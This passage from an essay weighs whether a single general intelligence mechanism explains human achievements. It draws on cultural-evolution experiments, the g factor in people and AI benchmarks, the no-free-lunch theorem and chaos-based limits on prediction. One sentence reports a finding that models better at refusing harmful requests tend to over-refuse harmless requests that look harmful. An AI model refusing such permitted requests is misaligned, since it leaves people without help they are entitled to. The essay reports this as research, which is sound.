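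Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version of the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels, but scores on the ten-question test were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. The researchers attribute this to the test, which asked people to compare wheels, whereas they had practised building them.

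Better theories may not have caused the higher speeds, since watching a fast wheel also helps someone write a good theory. The Lille finding that understanding did not improve now looks doubtful, though people can probably still improve a device faster than they can explain it. Even in Lille, participants must have had some sense of which settings were promising, since a chain that tried about one setting in 800 could hardly have come so close to the maximum by searching blindly.

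Researchers also disagree about what technical reasoning is and how much it can achieve on its own. Derex and colleagues, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, object that Osiurak and Reynaud ignore the time and energy it would take to acquire skills without learning from others. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* proposes that learners use reasoning to reconstruct a technique rather than copy it blindly. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, points out that experiments on technical reasoning show only that people in present-day Western societies reason when they work with tools. She suggests that people may acquire technical reasoning from their culture, as they do literacy. If she is right, people invented part of Yudkowsky's trick and teach it to each other.

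### Why copying needs people who find things out

Boyd and colleagues use their own models to show that copying can't be the whole explanation either. Suppose that working out a good technique takes 3 units of effort and brings in 10, a net gain of 7. A copier skips that effort and gains the full 10 if the technique still suits local conditions, so copiers multiply. As they do, more of them copy from other copiers, and conditions may have changed since anyone last tested the technique. Copying becomes less reliable until it too brings in 7 on average, which leaves everyone exactly as well off as if nobody had ever copied.

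Copying therefore helps a population only if it also leads to better techniques. People can study the world themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't, improve what they inherit, or choose carefully whom to copy. All of these require some individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) likewise finds that when individuals know too little, their behaviour is too unreliable to be worth copying.

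People can also hand down explanations. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the hypothetical example of a generation who believed that hawk feathers make the best arrows because hawks fly fast. Someone later realises that the feathers work because of the spiral shape they form on the shaft. Turkey feathers, which are easier to find, would work even better if twisted into the same shape. Anyone who had inherited only the rule "use hawk feathers" would have had no reason to try turkey feathers.

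Modern science depends on explanations far more than food preparation did. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that may be toxic, and the women who follow them give quite different reasons for doing so. Such a practice can spread because the women who follow it do well, whatever they believe. Nobody could have reached the Moon that way, because there was no earlier landing to copy. Engineers calculated the trajectories from Newton's laws, which apply to journeys nobody has made. The evidence for the cultural niche comes mostly from foraging societies, so it may lead us to underestimate what reasoning contributed to the later achievements on Yudkowsky's list.

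But those engineers learned Newton's laws from textbooks. Pinker stresses that scientific reasoning doesn't come naturally. Without teaching, most people's understanding of physics resembles the medieval theory of impetus, and counting often stops at "one, two, many". He thinks people get further by applying their understanding of space and force to abstract subjects, as when they speak of an inheritance "going" to someone. They also rely on institutions such as open debate and peer review, which go against the ordinary habit of deferring to authority. So on his account too, modern scientists' ability to reason comes partly from their culture.

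### A person or a society

Around 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and none of them could have reached the Moon alone. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's book to AI, adds that the engineers had the budget to keep building rockets that failed until they learned enough to build one that worked. The post also claims that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". This goes too far, because chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a culture and have produced nothing nearly as complex as a kayak.

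Differences between individual minds must explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, even if much of the human advantage is an ability to learn from others. Such differences probably explain little of the gap between people today and people 50,000 years ago. The people who spread out of Africa had brains much like ours but no farming or vaccines. Most of what people gained after that must have come from accumulated knowledge, larger populations and better ways of sharing what they knew. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces the beginnings of cumulative culture to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who live with many unrelated people and often move between camps, which allows ideas to spread.

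The second step of Yudkowsky's argument, that one capacity produced the human record, therefore needs rewording. Individual reasoning was necessary, but it took a society working over many generations to find the routes to vaccination and the Moon. No isolated person on record has reached distant ends without inherited knowledge. Burke and Wills were closer to being isolated and without such knowledge than the Apollo engineers were. Even they had inherited a great deal of knowledge, though little of it was about Cooper Creek.

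This also affects his claim that the capacity can exist in a stronger form. There is plenty of historical evidence that societies achieve more when they have more members, better records and faster communication, but much less evidence about what one far more intelligent individual could do with the same knowledge as everyone else.

### A reasoner that can copy itself

An AI system need not resemble an isolated person. The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues defines superintelligence by comparison with a society. On any one problem, the system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years and the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, that means achieving more in one year than people could in 300,000 person-years. This is a definition, not a forecast, but it shows how much a system would have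 to do to replace the many people who together reached the Moon.

Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that culture among digital systems would eventually evolve much faster than human culture does. They point out that such a system can take in several books in seconds and memorise a large part of what people have written. Operators can copy it together with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experience directly. People have to pass knowledge on through speech, writing and practice, which is slow. Among hunter-gatherers, according to data that Pinker cites, men don't bring in as much food as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. A copy of a skilled system would need no apprenticeship. A human group can also lose a skill such as kayak-building when an epidemic kills its elders, but a digital system's skills would survive as long as somebody kept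 a backup.

A system like this could be both an individual and a society, so it matters much less which of the two explains human success. That answers much of the objection to Yudkowsky's argument, but not all of it. The written record is incomplete, and it is weakest on practical skill. The Polar Inuit could have described a kayak but still couldn't build one. Copies of one system may also think alike. If so, a thousand copies failing to find a route would be little more evidence that no route exists than one copy failing, as with the ten teams with the same training in the earlier example. Genewein and colleagues consider societies of very different specialists as well as near-identical copies, and variety would reduce this problem. They also caution that a record of someone else's actions may not contain enough information about causes for a system to learn what it should do itself.

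Pooling what the copies know doesn't produce new observations. *Limits to Learning* contrasts most real tasks with the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero could generate nearly unlimited experience by playing against itself. Several of the recent AI achievements listed by Genewein and colleagues are mathematical proofs and computer programs, which a system can largely check on a computer. But if nobody had written down how the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo, a million copies could compare their guesses instantly, and someone would still have to analyse the plant or see who fell ill.

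## Whether one mechanism can explain many powers

A system that pools the experience of many copies would still need an ability that works on unfamiliar kinds of goals. Yudkowsky expects such an ability because he thinks the same mechanism produced vaccines, aircraft and wheat fields, and so will probably work on many new goals as well.

People have good reason to distrust such inferences. Nineteenth-century sellers of patent medicines promised that one bottle would cure consumption, rheumatism and baldness, and it usually cured none of them. Listing more diseases on the label attracted more customers, so a long list was poor evidence of what the medicine could do.

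Some medicines treat many diseases. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls, so it works against syphilis, scarlet fever and many cases of pneumonia. It does nothing against viruses, which have no cell walls, or against the few bacteria that live without them. Anyone who knows how penicillin works can predict which infections it will treat.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

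Suppose someone promises ten unrelated ends, and each has a 16 per cent chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.16^10, or about one in 90 million.

Now suppose that all ten ends depend on one cause, which has a 20 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, each end has an 80 per cent chance of success. Otherwise none succeeds. Each end still has a 16 per cent chance overall (0.2 × 0.8), but the chance that all ten succeed is now 0.2 × 0.8^10, or about 2 per cent, which is roughly two million times higher than if the ends were independent.

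| | Independent ends | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for each end | 16% | 16% |
| Average number of successes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance that all ten succeed | 1 in 90 million | 2% |
| Chance that none succeeds | 17% | 80% |
| Chance for each other end after one failure | 16% | 4% |
| Chance for each other end after one success | 16% | 80% |

A shared cause makes success across many powers much more plausible, as Yudkowsky suggests, but it also makes complete failure far more likely. It doesn't raise the average number of successes.

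It also makes the promise easier to test. If one end fails, the chance that the cause is real falls from 20 per cent to 0.04/0.84, or about 5 per cent, and the chance for each other end falls to about 4 per cent. One success proves the cause is real, but only on the assumption that nothing else could produce a success. If each end had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding for its own reasons when the shared cause was absent, one success would raise the chance for the next end to 65 per cent instead of 80.

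A failure is less informative when some ends have no route. If half of them have none, even a real cause would succeed only 40 per cent of the time, and one failure would lower the chance of reaching each of the other ends from 8 per cent to about 5. Explaining every failure by saying that the end had no route makes the promise almost impossible to test.

### Natural selection, electricity and computers

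Natural selection requires only that organisms vary, that offspring inherit the variations, and that some variations lead to more offspring than others. It produced eyes, wings, venom and immune systems. Understanding it also let Charles Darwin predict a moth that naturalists did not describe until 1903. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, and inferred that a moth with a tongue about that long must live there.

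The same understanding helps us see where selection does badly. Every stage has to work well enough for the animals to survive and breed, so selection can't go through a seriously harmful stage to reach a better one. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres that an engineer could avoid by drawing a shorter path.

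By 1900 electricity carried messages, lit streets and drove trams. Manufacturers also sold electric belts for weak nerves, indigestion and impotence. A customer might have reasoned that electricity had already done many surprising things and would probably do this too. This single-mechanism inference failed because a weak current through the skin had no effect on the causes of those complaints. Electricity later saved lives in pacemakers and defibrillators because heart muscle contracts in response to electrical signals.

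Even where electricity could help, each use needed its own inventions. Humphry Davy had produced electric light by the early 1800s, but household bulbs didn't become practical until about 1880, partly because they required a durable filament and a good vacuum pump.

For computers, we have a proof that one mechanism can do many tasks, so we don't have to rely on a list of successes. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He proved that one such machine, now known as a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if that machine's table is written on its tape. Ordinary computers can do the same, within the limits of their memory.

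The proof shows only what some machine of this type can do, not how fast it can do it. A computer could in principle play perfect chess by working back from every finished position. But chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that processed a billion of them a second would need over 10^27 years. Somebody also has to find the right program. Engineers had universal computers for about seventy years before anyone could make one translate ordinary prose well.

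Hassabis relied on this kind of universality in his argument with LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he wrote that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, and that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are roughly universal, which they doubt, real brains have finite memory, time and attention. This reply is fair if the question is what people can achieve in practice. Hassabis's claim about learning also goes beyond Turing's proof, which shows that a universal machine can run any program it is given but includes no method for working out the right program from data.

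### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch goes further and calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. He points out that systems built for a narrow purpose sometimes become universal after a small improvement. A script with one sign per word can record only the words it has signs for, but an alphabet invented to spell existing words can also spell every future one. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump. An alien or an AI system might think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers, so no kind of understanding would be beyond people.

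The universality of computation doesn't establish the universality of explanation. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word of the language. Similarly, a person who carried out an alien's reasoning step by step might not understand the result. Deutsch can answer that people create explanations as well as follow rules. But then the universality of explanation needs its own argument, and nobody has a proof of it comparable to Turing's proof for computation. Deutsch himself says that nobody yet knows how human creativity works.

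If he is right, one capacity can work on ends of any kind, which supports the third step of Yudkowsky's argument. The fourth step, that a stronger version would reach more ends, then becomes a claim about speed and memory. Differences in speed and memory can still be decisive. A person who did one arithmetic operation a second would need over 30 million years for a calculation that a modern AI chip finishes in about a second.

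### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum post by XiXiDu, turns one of Yudkowsky's arguments against him. Yudkowsky had complained that people use the word "emergence" as if it explained things, and XiXiDu makes the same complaint about "intelligence". The post's test is to take a prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and conquer the world, then delete the word "intelligence" or replace it with "magic". XiXiDu thinks the new version tells the reader just as much.

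One commenter replied that a cheetah's speed does explain why it wins a race, because it rules out other explanations, such as a head start or lazy opponents. Likewise, saying that a general won through intelligence rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck.

Another commenter pointed out that luck is hard to rule out. If battles are even, one in sixteen ordinary generals will win four in a row. Suppose that one general in twenty is good enough to win every time. The chance that a general is this good is only 46 per cent after four straight wins, but 87 per cent after seven. Even then, the wins are evidence of skill at winning battles, not of whether the general could also design a bridge.

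So the word explains something if people can measure the capacity on one set of ends and use the result to predict success on others. Whether they can is an empirical question, and there are also theoretical reasons to doubt it.

### No general problem and no free lunch

In 1992 the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that there can be no general problem solver because there is no general problem. He thought one mental mechanism was no more likely to let an animal find food, choose mates and avoid predators than one organ was to pump blood and digest food. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, also argue that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, often called modules.

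Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. People choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. But suppose the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, and the cards describe four customers. Most people then correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer, although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have a special ability to detect cheats. Other psychologists attribute the difference to familiarity or to how the rules are worded.

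Evolved modules can't fully explain the breadth of human abilities, because none of our ancestors needed to play chess or command a submarine. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people inside machines fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales. Cosmides and Tooby later named this ability improvisational intelligence and proposed that many specialised parts working together produce it. If they are right, Yudkowsky may still be right about how broad human intelligence is, even though he is wrong that it comes from "one trick".

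Symons also overlooks what different problems have in common. Finding food and building a boat both involve a present state, possible actions and a goal, which is why the General Problem Solver could use one method on several kinds of puzzle. Problems differ mostly in the knowledge they require. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore judge generality by how much a system can learn, not how much it knows. They compare someone who memorises the way to each shop with someone who studies a map of the town and can then plan journeys she has never made. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

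A mathematical objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose a search method looks for high values of an unknown function by testing one point after another, without repeats. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), with each sum running over every possible function f

Here m is the number of tests and d is the list of values they reveal. The equation means that, when all possible functions count equally, any given list of values is as likely with one method as with the other. No method can therefore beat any other on average, including random testing.

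A simpler case shows why. Exactly two sequences of ten binary digits begin with nine ones, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. If all sequences are equally likely, someone who sees nine ones and expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, no more often than someone who expects it to break.

The usual reply is that real problems share structure. Almost all possible functions look like random noise. Fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-digit sequences have a description more than 10 digits shorter than the sequence itself. The real world is far more regular. Planets keep to their orbits, and a metal will melt tomorrow at the same temperature as it did yesterday. So although the theorem rules out a method that is better for every conceivable world, Yudkowsky needs only one that works well in this world.

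Goldfeder and colleagues add the practical argument that a system dividing finite energy among more tasks has less for each, so a specialist should outperform it. This is correct if the tasks have nothing in common. But suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn, including 6 for skills that all ten share. Ten specialists need 100 units between them, while one generalist needs 6 + 10 × 4 = 46. With only 10 units available, specialising in one task is still better.

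Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He and LeCun disagree about what follows from this, and both cite chess. LeCun says that people "suck" at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. In reply, Hassabis calls it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

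Such a program is easy to write, which supports Hassabis's argument. If the end is strong chess, people have reached it indirectly by building a machine to play for them. Judging people by the chess they can play with their brains alone repeats the mistake of Yudkowsky's imaginary observer, who judged them by what they could do with their bodies alone.

### The general factor in human test scores

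In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, explained the pattern. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations, and one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. If g is a real capacity, it would be good evidence that one mechanism can explain many powers.

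But a common factor need not be a common cause. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast temperature, which determines the readings of several thermometers, with an economic index, which summarises many figures without causing any of them. They say that a century of research has produced no consensus on what g is, so it could be like the temperature or like the index.

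One alternative is that every test draws on several basic processes, and any two tests share some of them. Another is mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), adapted from models of ecosystems. In mutualism, abilities help each other grow. Vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for instance, and following arguments teaches new words. The growth of each ability follows this equation:

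dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, with the sum running over every other ability j

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ | The present level of ability i |
| aᵢ | How fast it grows |
| Kᵢ | The level it would reach without help from other abilities |
| Mᵢⱼ | How much ability j helps ability i |

Each ability xᵢ stops growing when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, where Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it. Suppose there are only two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. Someone with limits of 10 for reasoning and 4 for vocabulary ends up at 16 and 12. Someone with limits of 4 for both ends up at 8 and 8. Their vocabulary limits are the same, so the first person has a larger vocabulary only because of better reasoning.

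With more abilities, much weaker help is enough. If there are ten abilities, each helps every other with a strength of 0.075, and their limits vary independently and equally, then any two correlate at about 0.5. One factor would account for about 55 per cent of the variation, which is well within the range for real tests, even though the model contains no general capacity.

Correlations alone can't distinguish a mutualism model with equal links from a model with one general cause, because both can predict exactly the same pattern. Following people over time can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), by Rogier Kievit and colleagues, reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice. Those with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and the reverse was also true, which mutualism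 predicts and the g theory does not. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), by Kievit, Hofman and Nation, reports the same result in 227 children aged six to eight. Both studies cover only two abilities, so they don't rule out a general cause acting alongside mutualism.

The two explanations differ on what strengthening the mechanism would do. Strengthening a general cause would improve every ability that depends on it. In the ten-ability example, by contrast, raising the limit of one ability by 1 point would raise that ability by about 1.1 points and each of the others by only about 0.2.

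Even if g is real, it describes differences between people. The Moon landings depended on what nearly all people have and other animals lack, and test scores that compare people with each other aren't designed to measure that.

### The general factor in AI systems

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models, using their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, which is more than g accounts for in people.

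Part of the reason is that newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in one large collection of scores appears to stand in for model size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. After he removed the general improvement over time, the factor still accounted for 77 per cent. He also found the factor was weaker among models from April to September 2024 than among those from the preceding year, though he had only seven models from each period. He attributes this to developers beginning to specialise.

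Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether a general score can predict results on a benchmark left out of its calculation, using the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks in July 2026. Zhu predicted the scores on each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work from the scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation and three separate factors for 81 per cent, but this small advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A model's general score is therefore a good guide to how it will do on another test, at least when the test resembles those already in the set.

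How general a model seems depends on which tests people choose, because a single factor that explains results on one set of tests may not explain them on another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for only 47 per cent of the variation, while three accounted for 77 per cent. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a strong common factor in the creative work of 83 models, but the models' reasoning ability did not fully explain it.

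Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. The "deep" one is that a single ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on everything. The "contingent" one is that models have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same under either explanation.

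The post finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, much smaller factor. Models that score high on this factor are good at using computers to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that work on coding agents did not fully carry over to mathematics.

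Both explanations involve a shared cause. If that cause is an underlying ability, success should extend to ends that developers never considered. If it is the developers' money and effort, success should extend only to ends they are willing to pay for and can find suitable training data for.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have an uneven mix of abilities, which they call "strange intelligence". A person who does well on an IQ test is likely to be capable in other ways, but a language model can score above the human average on the same test without having those other abilities. They conclude that an excellent result on one type of task can't justify assumptions about other types. They also argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly regards AI as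 an "alien intelligence". According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she proposes to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

The benchmark results show that Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion is too strong, since a model's scores on some tasks help predict its scores on others. But people chose those tasks, and almost all of them take place on a computer, so the results provide little evidence about ends that require a laboratory or the cooperation of strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence has no simple scale, but argue that a large gap can still open up, as it did between humans and chimpanzees.

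### When past success supports a claim about new ends

A mechanism's past successes are better evidence of whether it can achieve a new end when people understand it well enough to predict where it will fail. Doctors understand penicillin that well, but nobody understands intelligence to the same degree. The theory of search offers some of this understanding. It suggests that a reasoner should do well where it can find useful subgoals and check each step, and badly where it can't see progress until the end.

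The new end must also depend on something the mechanism supplies. Electricity could restart a heart but could not cure indigestion. Intelligence supplies routes to ends, so it helps most when nobody has found a route yet.

Successes are stronger evidence that one mechanism explains many powers when they are unlike anything that shaped the mechanism. This is the best part of Yudkowsky's case, because human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, whose descendants went to the Moon. Such evidence is harder to get for AI systems, since outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

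Finally, a claim about a stronger version of the mechanism needs evidence that strengthening it improves results on several unrelated goals. Larger AI models score higher on many benchmarks. The human test scores are less helpful because they are consistent with both a general cause and a network of abilities in which improving one does little for the rest.

By these standards, the vaccines and aircraft that reasoning has produced are a fair reason to expect it to find better battery materials, because many possible compounds remain untested and chemists can measure how well each one works. Those successes are a much weaker reason to expect reliable earthquake prediction, because the ground may give no usable signal before a large earthquake.

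## Limits that hold for any reasoner

If the ground gives no usable signal before a large earthquake, no reasoner, however intelligent, can predict the earthquake from measurements of the ground. Such a task has no headroom, meaning no gap between the best current human performance and the best that any reasoner could achieve.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two reasons a task may have little headroom for improving on human performance. People may already do it almost perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a careful player never loses, so even a superintelligence could at best draw against one. Or the task may be so hard that no reasoner can do it well. In rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who chooses by rolling a die, every strategy wins a third of the rounds on average. Against ordinary people, who fall into patterns, a good player can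 win more often, so headroom can depend on small details of the task.

### Errors that grow

Heninger and Johnson argue that in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially, approximate knowledge of the present soon becomes useless for predicting the future. They were responding to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future.

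Heninger (2023) works through an example from pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Two balls that hit a disk at slightly different points leave in slightly different directions, so the gap between them widens on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between disks and R is their radius, which here gives 2 × 5/2, or 5. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5^12, to about 2.4 centimetres, and the ball may miss the next disk completely. Quantum mechanics prevents any reasoner from aiming the ball with an error much smaller than an atom.

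In general, an initial error δ grows to δe^(λt) after a time t. Setting this equal to the largest acceptable error, Δ, gives the prediction time:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The prediction time: how far ahead a forecast is still accurate enough to use |
| λ | The Lyapunov exponent: how fast small errors grow. An error becomes e (about 2.7) times larger in each period of length 1/λ, the Lyapunov time |
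| ln | The natural logarithm |
| Δ | The largest error the forecaster can accept |
| δ | The error in the initial measurement |

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, so that their growth rate λ is about 0.46 per day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.46, or about 15 days. Another 15 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

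*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows this with a simple rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 at each step. Measuring the starting number a million times more accurately extended the forecast from 49 steps to 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. This conclusion is too broad, because many plans don't depend on a chaotic system, and some chaotic systems change very slowly. The Solar System is chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is about five million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

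Better methods can also get more out of the same measurements. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems and found that the best machine learning models stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows by a factor of about 26 billion over that period, so such forecasts need almost exact starting data, which is available for simulated systems but not for the atmosphere.

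### The two-week weather limit

According to the formula, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked if their measurements kept improving. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who pioneered chaos theory, later proposed, however, that in some fluids the prediction time is finite. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes his claim that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

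The reason is that errors in small motions, such as those inside a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, 2.5 days to reach the medium-sized systems from those half as big, and half as long again at each smaller scale. Measuring ever finer detail then adds 2.5 days to the forecast, then 1.25, and so on, so the total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, never exceeds 10 days.

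Most estimates put the limit for forecasting the real atmosphere at around two weeks. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports a study that found that daily mid-latitude weather could be forecast reliably 9 to 10 days ahead, and that new technology could add another 4 or 5 days. The meteorologist Craig, who uses a stricter standard of accuracy, puts the range of the leading European model at 7 days and the limit at 13. He estimates that a perfect model would add 1 or 2 days and better measurements another 4 or 5, with the limit reached once initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. The range could therefore nearly double, but no reasoner could forecast a particular day's weather a year ahead.

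The figure is uncertain. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes a scientist who sees "no reason that it is a fixed number", since it should vary with the region and the type of weather. Physics World reports a much higher estimate of about 129 days.

AI has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Voosen (*30-day forecast*, 2025) reports that University of Washington researchers made accurate forecasts more than 30 days ahead by adjusting the starting conditions in Google's GraphCast model, though they had tested the method only on past weather. Selz and Craig (*Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect*, 2026) found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the rapid growth of small errors in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit to predictability, and others showed one only because of numerical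 noise. Hakim (2025) notes that machine learning models strongly damp small-scale motions, where Lorenz's fast-growing errors begin. An accurate long-range forecast from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere itself is predictable that far ahead.

Some facts about chaotic systems remain predictable. Next July in London will almost certainly be warmer on average than January, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day that month. Heninger and Johnson caution that in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

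### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger argues that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to do consistently well. He explains that professionals avoid the problem by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to the flippers, away from the chaotic parts of the board. Commenters on the forum version, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, point out that experts can keep a ball in play for a very long time. They add that someone who only wanted a high score could use a magnet to move the ball, or reprogram the machine.

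Frequent small corrections can replace a long forecast. Suppose a player could see the ball to within a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres before each correction, however long the game lasted. A player who could only launch the ball could not predict its path after 12 bounces, even with atomic precision.

The research group AI Impacts gives two conditions for this kind of control. The controller must be able to influence the system in the same way as one of the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and to do so faster than the Lyapunov time. When both conditions hold, chaos can help, because a small push has a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet while burning very little fuel.

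People can also protect themselves from a system they can neither predict nor control. A greenhouse protects crops from weather nobody foresaw, and flexible bearings under a building help it survive an earthquake nobody predicted. People can therefore still reach an end such as keeping people alive when an earthquake is unpredictable, but these alternatives don't help if the end is the prediction itself.

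Other people are a harder case because they can respond. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. However, a swindler only needs to respond to each answer as it comes, not forecast the whole conversation. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that those limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

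*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2016 preprint, makes a more general reply, to the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that limits on prediction also limit how intelligent anything can be. The preprint accepts that such limits exist but finds no reason to think people are close to them. Chaos can show that a limit exists, but how far below it people are has to be measured separately for each task.

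### Physics, computation and logic

In their report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any AI system, however advanced.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, and the speed, energy use and memory of computers | A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough | Measuring five-year survival takes five years |
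| Manipulation of matter | What anyone can build, how fast and with how much energy | A particle collider needs years of construction |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control with incomplete or imprecise observations | Pinball after 12 bounces |
| Complexity | Problems that take too long to compute | The hardest planning problems |
| Logic | Questions that no general method can answer | Whether an arbitrary program will ever stop |

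Some of these limits are far beyond anything people can do today. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at room temperature at about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A computer running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could therefore erase up to about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

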